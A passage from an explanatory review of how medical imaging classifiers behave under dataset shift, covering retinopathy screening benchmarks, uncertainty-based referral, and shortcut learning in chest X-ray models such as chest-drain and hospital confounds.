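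The severe test may also be slightly too easy. The image counts show that 1,581 of the 3,524 severe photographs came from the original training set. Kaggle's photographs come in pairs, one for each eye, so a network may have trained on the milder eye of a patient whose worse eye is in the test. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), a review of retinopathy screening research, warns that splitting a patient's eyes between training and test sets inflates results.

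In Country Shift, the difference in class balance is the main thing that can make a comparison of accuracy misleading. Referable disease is about twice as common in APTOS (41%) as in the EyePACS test photographs (19%). A network with 80% sensitivity and 92% specificity on both sets would be 89.7% accurate on EyePACS and 87.1% on APTOS, so its accuracy would drop by 2.6 points even though it recognised the disease equally well in both.

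### How selective prediction works

Sending the doubtful cases to a doctor and scoring the program on the rest is called selective prediction. It takes five steps:

1. Run the network on each photograph, several times if the method allows it, and average the results to get one probability $p$ of referable disease.
2. Calculate the uncertainty from $p$.
3. Sort the photographs by uncertainty and refer the top share $\tau$ to a doctor.
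4. Score the network on the photographs that remain.
5. Repeat for other values of $\tau$.

The uncertainty in step 2 is the entropy

$$H(p) = -\,p\log p \;-\; (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and the clinic refers the 200 with the highest uncertainty. If those 200 include 60 of the 100 errors, 40 errors remain in the other 800, and the network's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. If the uncertainty were unrelated to the errors, the 200 would include about 20 errors and accuracy would stay at about 90%. If they included only 5, accuracy would fall to 88.1%, and the clinic would do better to refer photographs at random.

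The entropy combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the photograph, which may be blurred or borderline. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model and its training, and shows up as disagreement between runs. For example, five runs that give 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 average 0.6, with an entropy of 0.67. The separate runs have an average entropy of 0.52, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.15 is epistemic. Five runs that all gave 0.6 would have the same total entropy. The benchmark ranks photographs by this total, so disagreement between runs affects a referral only by moving the average closer to 0.5.

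### Single networks, dropout, variational methods and ensembles

The methods in the benchmark differ mainly in how they produce several predictions for one photograph. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each parameter, so it gives one prediction. Monte Carlo dropout produces several by switching off a random part of the network on each run.

Variational methods learn a range of plausible values for each parameter and draw new values for each run. The simplest, mean-field, gives every parameter its own independent range. The radial version draws the values differently, and the rank-1 version limits the randomness to a small set of multipliers. The function-space version makes its starting assumptions about the network's outputs instead of its parameters. Band and colleagues' ensembles average the outputs of three separately trained networks. They used ResNet-50s throughout and trained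 each method six times from different random seeds.

### From American to Indian photographs

In the 2019 benchmark, classifiers did worse on the APTOS photographs from India than on the Kaggle photographs, but their uncertainty estimates still helped in choosing which cases to refer. Without referral, the ordinary network's AUROC was 0.820 on Kaggle and 0.738 on APTOS. When Filos and colleagues referred the most uncertain half of the cases, its AUROC on the rest rose to 0.849 and 0.763. An ensemble of dropout networks did best on both collections, and referral raised its AUROC on APTOS from 0.772 to 0.823.

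Band and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their table gives AUROC, first for one network and then for an ensemble of three.

| Method | EyePACS, none referred | EyePACS, half referred | APTOS, none referred | APTOS, half referred | APTOS, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.874 / 0.903 | 0.911 / 0.917 | 0.922 / 0.942 | 0.801 / 0.912 | 0.554 / 0.674 |
| Dropout | 0.914 / 0.925 | 0.953 / 0.958 | 0.940 / 0.941 | 0.874 / 0.868 | 0.653 / 0.623 |
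| Mean-field | 0.833 / 0.854 | 0.855 / 0.863 | 0.914 / 0.932 | 0.938 / 0.949 | 0.930 / 0.942 |
| Radial | 0.832 / 0.849 | 0.889 / 0.914 | 0.907 / 0.918 | 0.820 / 0.786 | 0.664 / 0.609 |
| Function-space | 0.885 / 0.903 | 0.910 / 0.921 | 0.941 / 0.946 | 0.906 / 0.907 | 0.772 / 0.741 |
| Rank-1 | 0.856 / 0.895 | 0.871 / 0.885 | 0.925 / 0.941 | 0.901 / 0.949 | 0.751 / 0.924 |

Every method had a higher AUROC on the Indian photographs (APTOS) than on the American ones (EyePACS). British screening guidance requires at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Only the dropout methods met that standard on EyePACS, but nearly all met it on APTOS. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.2%, but a difference in class balance alone could explain a drop of that size.

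The mix of grades in APTOS does not explain the higher AUROC there. Band and colleagues drew 10,000 photographs from APTOS, with repeats, to match the proportions of the five grades in EyePACS, and the ROC curves improved further. They suggest that differences in cameras or patients explain the higher AUROC. The noisy grades in EyePACS could also have lowered the AUROC measured on that dataset.

The 2019 and 2022 results used the same two collections, so the networks and the image preparation must largely explain the fall in one and the rise in the other. Filos and colleagues used a network about a tenth the size of a ResNet-50. Band and colleagues also prepared the photographs with the method of the Kaggle contest's winner, which subtracts the average colour around each point. This probably removes some lighting differences between cameras, though neither paper tested that explanation. The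 effect of a new country therefore depends partly on the software, and a result for one network may not hold for another.

Most of the later networks failed at referral. The share of errors in the referred half can be calculated from the published accuracies. Referring half the photographs raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 88.6% to 95.9% on EyePACS, so that half contained about 82% of the errors. On APTOS, accuracy rose only from 86.2% to 87.6%, so the referred half contained about 55% of the errors, compared with 50% for a random half. Between EyePACS and APTOS, the share fell from 87% to 52% for the dropout ensemble, the best method on EyePACS, but only from 81% to 76% for the mean-field ensemble.

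One reason is that most of the networks were no less certain on the unfamiliar photographs. Band and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could pick out the Indian APTOS photographs from a mixture of APTOS and EyePACS photographs. For the ordinary network, the AUROC was 0.376, so a random APTOS photograph usually had lower uncertainty than a random EyePACS one. The best method, the mean-field ensemble, reached only 0.524.

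AUROC makes the failure look worse than accuracy does. With 70% of the APTOS photographs referred, the ordinary network's AUROC on the rest was 0.554, close to chance, but its accuracy was 85.4%. A likely explanation is that most of the remaining photographs, including some of diseased eyes, had scores near zero. The network would then be right about the many healthy eyes but unable to rank the missed cases above them. These missed cases would matter most to a clinic, because no doctor would look at them.

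No method was best on both datasets. The dropout ensemble was best on EyePACS, with or without referral. On APTOS, the function-space ensemble was best without referral, and the mean-field ensemble was best at 70% referral, although mean-field networks were among the weakest on EyePACS. A developer who chose the dropout ensemble for its results on the American photographs in EyePACS would have found that referral barely helped it on the Indian photographs in APTOS.

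Using local photographs to choose a method's settings can help. Band and colleagues repeated the experiment, but chose each method's settings using 733 other APTOS photographs together with EyePACS ones. They did not train on the Indian photographs. Averaged over all referral rates, the radial ensemble's AUROC on APTOS rose from 0.762 to 0.953, the highest of any method. The dropout ensemble improved from 0.794 to 0.869, but the ensemble of ordinary networks did not improve and the rank-1 ensemble got worse.

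Image preparation mattered as much as the choice of method. When Band and colleagues averaged the colour over a wider area before subtracting that average, the AUROC at 70% referral rose from 0.674 to 0.822 for the ensemble of ordinary networks.

### From moderate to severe disease

Severe retinopathy usually has more of the same signs as moderate retinopathy, which should make it easier to recognise, but it can also have new ones, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye. The next table gives sensitivity on the 3,524 severe and proliferative photographs, again for one network and for an ensemble of three. The first column of figures gives AUROC on the milder photographs for comparison.

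| Method | AUROC, milder photographs | Sensitivity, none referred | Sensitivity, half referred | Sensitivity, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.820 / 0.851 | 74.4% / 74.5% | 93.2% / 89.8% | 98.6% / 97.0% |
| Dropout | 0.892 / 0.906 | 86.4% / 87.4% | 99.5% / 99.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Mean-field | 0.813 / 0.852 | 71.5% / 73.5% | 86.7% / 87.4% | 94.1% / 94.2% |
| Radial | 0.769 / 0.813 | 52.0% / 54.4% | 59.3% / 58.0% | 63.9% / 60.6% |
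| Function-space | 0.832 / 0.862 | 68.6% / 69.3% | 88.5% / 86.3% | 99.6% / 99.4% |
| Rank-1 | 0.816 / 0.851 | 67.5% / 69.7% | 82.6% / 81.6% | 92.7% / 92.0% |

Dropout performed best on both sets of photographs. The uncertainty estimates were useful here, since referring uncertain cases raised sensitivity for every method, though only slightly for the radial one. Band and colleagues concluded that the methods generalise reasonably well, and were surprised that AUROC rose when they added the severe cases.

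That conclusion is generous, since the ordinary network missed a quarter of the patients who most need treatment. The AUROC hides this because it depends only on the ranking. AUROC on the combined set is an average over all the diseased photographs:

$$A_{\text{joint}} = \frac{n_{\text{mod}}\,A_{\text{mod}} + n_{\text{sev}}\,A_{\text{sev}}}{n_{\text{mod}} + n_{\text{sev}}}$$

There are about 6,250 moderate cases and 3,524 severe ones. The ordinary network's AUROC was 0.820 for the moderate cases and 0.863 for the combined set, which implies about 0.94 for the severe cases. The network ranked severe cases well above healthy eyes but gave many of them scores below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these cases but cause more false alarms.

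Accuracy on the milder photographs would not have revealed the problem either, because about 85% of them show no referable disease. The radial network was 86.7% accurate on them and the ordinary network 87.9%, but the two were 22 points apart on severe disease.

The published comparison does not include an otherwise identical network trained on all five grades. Without it, readers cannot tell how many severe cases the network missed because some grades were left out of its training and how many it would have missed anyway.

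A clinic also can't use the referral figures for severe disease to work out how many doctors it needs. "Half referred" means half of the severe cases, but a clinic sees those mixed with many more healthy patients and doesn't know which is which. It would have to set one uncertainty limit for everyone, and the share of severe cases above that limit could be much smaller or larger than half.

Band and colleagues expected a good network to classify severe disease correctly but with more uncertainty, because the cases were unfamiliar. The best method, a single dropout network, did not behave this way. It gave a random severe photograph a higher uncertainty than a random milder one only 35% of the time. The radial ensemble did so 80% of the time, but it missed almost half the severe cases. Low uncertainty on unfamiliar images is harmless when the answers are right, so a test that only measures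 whether uncertainty rises on such images could favour the worse classifier.

### Photographs the program rejects

RETINA requires a prediction for every photograph, however poor. A program in a clinic can reject a photograph instead, and this option proved important in Google's work in Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared Google's retinopathy system with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the country's national screening programme, all of them gradable.

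Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used the system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The fieldwork took place in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the system had been 90% accurate in the laboratory but rejected many of the clinics' photographs. Nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly and in poor light. The 2019 comparison could not have revealed this problem, because it included only gradable photographs.

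A rejection differs from an uncertain prediction because the program gives no probability. The result is much the same for the patient, since someone has to take another photograph or a doctor has to examine the eye. A clinic therefore has to count rejections as well as referrals when it plans staffing.

In an American comparison reported by MDedge, a medical news outlet, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained ophthalmic photographer. If both kinds of clinic used the same network and followed up every ungradable photograph plus the most uncertain fifth of the rest, the primary care sites would have to follow up 540 of every 1,000 photographs and the specialty clinics 316.

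How researchers handle rejected photographs also affects a test's results. Leaving them out can remove many of the sickest patients, as it would in the EyeQ dataset. Counting every rejection as a referral raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

Later results from Thailand were better. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the system during screening visits in the national programme and followed 7,651 patients. For vision-threatening retinopathy, a narrower category than referable disease, the system had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who reviewed the photographs. Chance would not easily explain the difference in sensitivity.

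These results are compatible with the trouble in the 11 clinics, because the prospective study measured how often the diagnoses were right, while the clinic study looked at how the system fitted into the nurses' work. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues also write that large programmes must take working conditions and workflow into account. The prospective result is much stronger evidence about the product than any RETINA score, but it applies to only one system and one country's programme.

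### Retinal foundation models

RETFound is a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled retinal images, and researchers now build retinopathy classifiers on it. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025), a version of RETFound with 303 million parameters did best of 12 model configurations at grading the severity of retinopathy, with 71.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.932 on validation images. At detecting diabetic macular edema, a general-purpose network with 27.6 million parameters did slightly better than RETFound (99.2% against 99.1%).

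Such scores don't show whether pretraining on retinas helps with a new camera or country. *FOCUS* (2026) is a benchmark that addresses this question by comparing how well models transfer between collections of retinal photographs. Where the data allow, it also reports results by image quality, age and sex. Its documentation rules out using it to validate a product for clinical use.

Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, tested how well both accuracy and uncertainty transfer. He kept RETFound, which turned each photograph into 1,024 numbers, fixed and trained only a small final layer on APTOS. The most successful type of final layer was meant to give higher uncertainty to images unlike the training data. He then tested this layer on DDR, the Chinese collection, without retraining.

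| | APTOS | DDR |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.971 | 0.583 |
| Sensitivity | 98.1% | 27.0% |
| Specificity | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| Referable cases missed | 3 of 154 | 616 of 844 |

The numbers RETFound produced for the DDR photographs were still informative, as shown by the AUROC of 0.869 that a simple final layer reached when trained on DDR. But using a retinal foundation model did not make the original final layer transfer well to DDR. Mardhani cautions that this result applies to his implementation, not to every method of this type. The original final layer was also trained on only 2,930 photographs, compared with the 35,126 that Band and colleagues used.

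Referral failed on DDR as well. After Mardhani referred the most uncertain fifth of the photographs, 519 of the 616 missed cases remained. Referring a random fifth would have left about 493.

On APTOS, the same kind of referral sent 73 of 366 photographs to a doctor and left no missed cases among the rest, but there had been only three missed cases without referral. Mardhani could also remove those three by lowering the threshold, which produced 67 false alarms. His figures imply that referral would send almost as many healthy patients to a doctor, 62 in total, 48 because of uncertainty and 14 because of false alarms. He prefers referral because the answers that remain automatic are more accurate.

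The APTOS and DDR photographs differ in country, clinics and graders as well as equipment, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the camera. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) uses RETFound-Green, a smaller relative of RETFound, to examine desktop cameras, and also varies the input image size. It cites earlier work by Han and colleagues in which performance at detecting referable retinopathy ranged from 0.818 to 0.978 across camera models. Unless the same patients were photographed with every camera, that range also includes differences between clinics and patients. Photographing each eye with two cameras on the same day would separate the camera's effect from those differences.

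## Chest X-ray classifiers tested on other hospitals, on photographs of films and without chest drains

The chest classifier that Finlayson and colleagues attacked in 2018 looked for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in ChestX-ray14, with an AUROC of 0.937 before the attack. That score does not show it recognised collapsed lungs, because most images with this label also show a chest drain, and a network can score well by finding the drain.

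### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured how much the drain matters using a public copy of CheXNet. Oakden-Rayner noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no drain, so he sorted all the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed one. The network's AUROC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, compared with 0.87 for pneumothorax overall.

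Patients without a drain need the classifier most, because nobody has treated them yet and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem hidden stratification, where one label covers several kinds of case and a good average hides poor performance on one of them. They also found it in hip X-rays, where a network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

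The size of the drain effect is uncertain. The paper reports that 80% of the pneumothorax images show a drain. If the comparison images are the same throughout, the overall AUROC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, not the reported 0.87. Wrong labels are a bigger problem. Oakden-Rayner's check of ChestX-ray14 found that only 60% of the pneumothorax labels were right when there was no drain. By the formula for wrong labels given earlier, a network with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.77 on such images, so label errors alone could produce nearly the whole gap. But if the 60% comes from a sample of 50 images, it rests on only about ten.

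*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that classifiers were more confident of pneumothorax when the image showed a drain, whether or not the label was positive. This held for both men and women and in two datasets. Label errors can't explain why a drain raises the score of a patient who has no pneumothorax. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six newer models, which learn by matching images with text, and all six did worse on images without drains.

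Both kinds of study need to know which images show a drain. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), the NEATX collection has manual drain labels for 3,709 pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14, but none for the other images. Researchers therefore train a network on the NEATX labels and use it to label the rest. Its labels are less certain for patients without pneumothorax, because it was trained only on patients who had it.

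Chest drains can make a robustness score for pneumothorax almost meaningless. If 80% of pneumothorax images and 5% of the others show a drain, a program that detects only drains has an AUROC of 0.875 (the average of 0.80 and 0.95), about the same as the CheXNet copy's. A mild blur might hide the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung but leave the drain, a long, conspicuous tube, visible. The program would look perfectly robust because its score would not change.

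A real network probably uses both signs. Suppose blur lowers its AUROC from 0.77 to 0.50 on images without a drain and leaves it at 0.94 on images with one. If 80% of the images have drains, the overall AUROC falls from 0.91 to 0.85. A reader would see only a modest loss, even though the network had become useless for untreated patients. The 2018 attack is similarly ambiguous, because the perturbations may have worked by hiding or imitating drains.

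### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that a network can also use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue, which is less directly related to the disease than a drain is. They rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on the 112,120 NIH images of ChestX-ray14, on 42,396 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or on both. They tested each version on new patients from those two hospitals and on 3,807 images from Indiana University's network. The table gives AUROC for pneumonia.

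| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Two networks, each trained at a different hospital, had AUROCs 0.055 and 0.085 lower when tested at the other's hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so each AUROC there could be off by about 0.08.

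The network trained on both hospitals did about as well on each hospital's images as a network trained at that hospital alone. Its AUROC on the pooled test, 0.931, was far higher than the others' because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% of which had the label, than in the NIH images, where 1.2% did. AUROC compares pairs of images, and most pairs in the pooled test match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. The shares in the next table follow from the published precision and AUROC figures.

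| Pneumonia image | Other image | Share of pairs | Right order from hospital alone | Right order from joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 74% | 100% | at least 98% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 50% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6% | 50% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | 0% | unknown |

Zech and colleagues confirmed that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs showed, would give an AUROC of 0.861. The paper's best-known result, the joint network's fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, happened mostly because the network could no longer gain from telling those two sources apart. Its AUROC in Indiana was still the highest of the three networks, though with 39 cases that could be luck.

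To test the explanation, they built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives these AUROCs:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Same two hospitals | Indiana |
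|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network did on new patients from those hospitals, and these gains are far larger than chance would explain. Its score in Indiana fell by 0.03 to 0.09. Each drop is less certain on its own, again because of the 39 cases, but the score fell all four times.

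Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. But when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the marker would therefore not solve the problem, although cropping did remove the effect of pen marks on skin.

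Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't avoid this problem either. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those of its emergency department without an error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so recognising the machine would help a little with the diagnosis.

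Training can remove some shortcuts. Technicians usually X-ray standing patients from back to front but bedridden ones from front to back, so a classifier can use the direction as a clue to how ill the patient is. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier to ignore the direction, and it did better than a classifier with standard training on images from an outside hospital.

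### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the dataset

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Following the earlier work, they took 408 positive images from an online collection of figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and all their negatives from ChestX-ray14. Janizek called this arrangement "worst-case confounding" in a university news article (Allen School, 2021). Any difference between the two sources perfectly separates positive from negative images, so a network can learn to recognise the source and ignore the disease.

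The networks did very well on new images from the sources they were trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. This presumably means half of their advantage over chance, since halving a near-perfect AUROC would reduce it to about chance level. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did well on new Spanish images but poorly on images from other sources.

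DeGrave and colleagues tried to rule out other causes of the drop on outside data. Simpler networks had the same gap. The gap was also the same when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which removed infected patients whose X-rays looked normal.

They then looked for the shortcuts themselves, in three steps:

1. They drew saliency maps, which often highlighted left-right markers, image corners and the diaphragm as well as the lungs.
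2. They trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into ones that resembled the positive set, and the reverse. It changed the whiteness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.
3. They edited images by hand and measured how the classifier's output changed.

Editing the images gives the strongest evidence, because it shows that a feature affects the classifier's output and not merely that it differs between datasets. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-negative image and a positive one. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The published p-values imply that only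 four of these raised the negative image's score as much as the marker did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These are individual examples, so they don't give the average effect of a marker.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray and the patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that guesses from sex will keep part of its score at the new one. They conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, but they measured only the half of the performance that disappeared at new hospitals, and had to judge how much of the other half comes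 from shortcuts.

The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such networks was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

Better data can make a classifier more stable. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from the developers' own source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections. The classifier is a mediocre test for COVID-19, with a sensitivity of only 45% to 52% at one fixed threshold, but its AUROC on the developers' own source was a fair guide to its AUROC elsewhere.

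*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined the same three outside collections with networks that respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell positives from negatives, that property is a shortcut in the dataset. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in the three outside collections, which medical professionals had curated. Neither property therefore explains the stable scores, though sex or patient position still might.

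### Phone photographs of X-rays

In many poorer countries, doctors still read X-rays on film, and some send phone photographs of the films to colleagues for a second opinion. Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) made the *CheXphoto* dataset to test whether classifiers can handle these photographs. They displayed 10,507 CheXpert X-rays on a monitor and photographed them automatically with a Nokia phone on a tripod, changing the room, lighting and angle between batches. A physician photographed 1,000 of these X-rays again with a hand-held iPhone.

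They also altered the same 10,507 X-rays digitally. One set of changes multiplied contrast and brightness by about 1.1 or 0.83. Another added glare, the striped moiré pattern that appears in photographs of screens, and a tilt that moved each corner inward by up to 5%. A physician checked that the altered images could still be used for diagnosis.

The test set consists of iPhone photographs of 668 X-rays from 500 patients, and its labels are secret. Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, ran eight leading entries from the CheXpert competition on these photographs and on the originals, without retraining them. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which they calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives:

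$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. The table gives the average over the eight models, next to results for three radiologists who read the original X-rays.

| Finding | Models, originals | Models, photographs | Radiologists, originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.671 |
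| Edema (fluid in the lung tissue) | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.507 |
| Atelectasis (airless lung tissue) | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.548 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.336 | 0.316 | 0.359 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.643 | 0.580 | 0.566 |
| Published average | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.568 |

All eight models did significantly worse on photographs, but the average loss was only 0.036. On the photographs, three models were significantly worse than the radiologists overall, and seven were worse at finding effusions. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.871 to 0.856 in *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report of the test, and from 0.924 to 0.916 for the top ten models in *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, 2020).

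These photographs were easy because the physician held the phone steady, centred the lungs and photographed a monitor rather than a film. CheXphoto's validation set includes 200 photographs of real films on a light box, but the eight models' published results do not cover them. The models were also among the strongest available, each averaging 8 to 32 networks. A single network could do much worse on a photograph of a creased film taken in a dim ward.

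Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested the eight models on 420 images from ChestX-ray14, a dataset from a different hospital than the one that supplied the models' training images. The models' average MCC was 0.578, against 0.537 for radiologists on the same images, and five models did significantly better than the radiologists.

For an enlarged heart, the models' MCC fell from 0.643 on the Stanford images to 0.517 on the NIH ones. The radiologists' MCC also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492, so part of the models' drop probably reflects harder images or noisier labels rather than a failure to transfer.

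This seems to contradict Zech's results, and Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that larger and better datasets explain the difference. The tests also differed in that Zech's largest drop came from training on pooled data from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, while the CheXpert models were trained on data from one hospital. The later test covered five findings, which did not include pneumonia or pneumothorax, so it provides no evidence about drains.

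### Altered images and missing knowledge of the disease

A classifier can fail on a blurred X-ray because the blur hides the signs it uses, or at a new hospital because it never used signs of the disease. These failures need different tests. CheXphoto pairs X-rays with photographs of them, so any drop in performance must come from the photography. But the photographs still show the drain, the marker and the patient's position. A model that relies on these could do well on both versions, so a small drop is no evidence that it uses signs of the disease.

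Researchers have to separate the disease from the shortcut to find out whether a classifier detects the disease. Oakden-Rayner did this by choosing patients without chest drains, and DeGrave and colleagues did it by moving markers between images. Testing at another hospital also works if the shortcut doesn't exist there.

The remedies also differ. Training on blurred or photographed X-rays can help with poor images, but a network that relies on drains to detect pneumothorax may only learn to recognise them in blurred images. To unlearn the shortcut, it needs training images in which drains are a poor guide to pneumothorax, or a method that compensates for the link between them. Researchers first have to know which images show drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a drain classifier to label CheXpert, which has no drain labels. The classifier had an AUROC of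 0.84 on 60 test images, so the researchers kept only images with very high or very low scores. They then built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax patients had a drain, deliberately creating the shortcut so that they could compare remedies.

Most networks probably fall between the two extremes. The CheXNet copy scored well above chance on X-rays without chest drains, and DeGrave's generative network changed the lungs as well as the markers. The same network can therefore lose part of its score to blur and another part to a change of hospital.

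### Hospitals and patient groups in recent studies

Age, sex and race can also act as shortcuts, because a network can often detect them in an X-ray and diseases are more common in some groups. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) tested classifiers trained on six X-ray datasets for these shortcuts, and examined whether performance gaps between groups change when a classifier moves to a new hospital. A correction made at the first hospital may not work at the second, because the link between group and disease can be different there.

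Later studies take more care in interpreting performance gaps between groups. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* found differences by age but more equal results by sex and race. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resamples its MIMIC-CXR test images so that every group is equally represented and has the same disease rate. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) goes further and gives every group the same mix of findings and labels. It reports that a good average can hide severe failure on particular findings in models that take both images and text. To check that wrong labels had not caused this result, the researchers repeated the main test on a pneumothorax set in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

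Two groups with the same disease rate can differ in how hard their cases are to detect. Suppose 80% of men with pneumothorax and 60% of women with it have a chest drain, and a network has Oakden-Rayner's AUROCs in both sexes, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its overall AUROC would be 0.91 for men and 0.87 for women, even though it treats a man and a woman with the same X-ray alike. *Slicing Through Bias* tested for this on CheXpert by equalising the share of drains and comparing the sexes again.

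Researchers can balance data only for features that somebody has recorded, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records rarely describe how a machine made an image. Dividing patients by age or sex will therefore not reveal errors that depend on those details. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had tried to find hidden groups automatically, by clustering images according to the network's internal numbers. They compared two clusters for pneumothorax, and drains appeared in 17% of images in the cluster with more errors and 84% in the other. The method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where the hidden groups were about equally common in each cluster. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* suggests that this may happen because training tends to make a network discard differences in image quality, so its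 internal numbers may no longer contain information about the cause of the errors.

Rafferty and Rajan designed a broader test across hospitals using MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, a Spanish collection of about 160,000 X-rays. They trained on each in turn, chose the threshold on images from the same source, and applied it unchanged to the other three. This is closer to how a hospital would use a purchased classifier than Zech's method, which set a new threshold on each test set to reach 95% sensitivity. They also used only X-rays taken from back to front. This prevents classifiers from using the direction of the X-ray as a shortcut, but it excludes most patients too ill to stand, for whom a missed pneumothorax or pneumonia may be most dangerous.

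## Shared corruption test sets, from small classifiers to vision-language models

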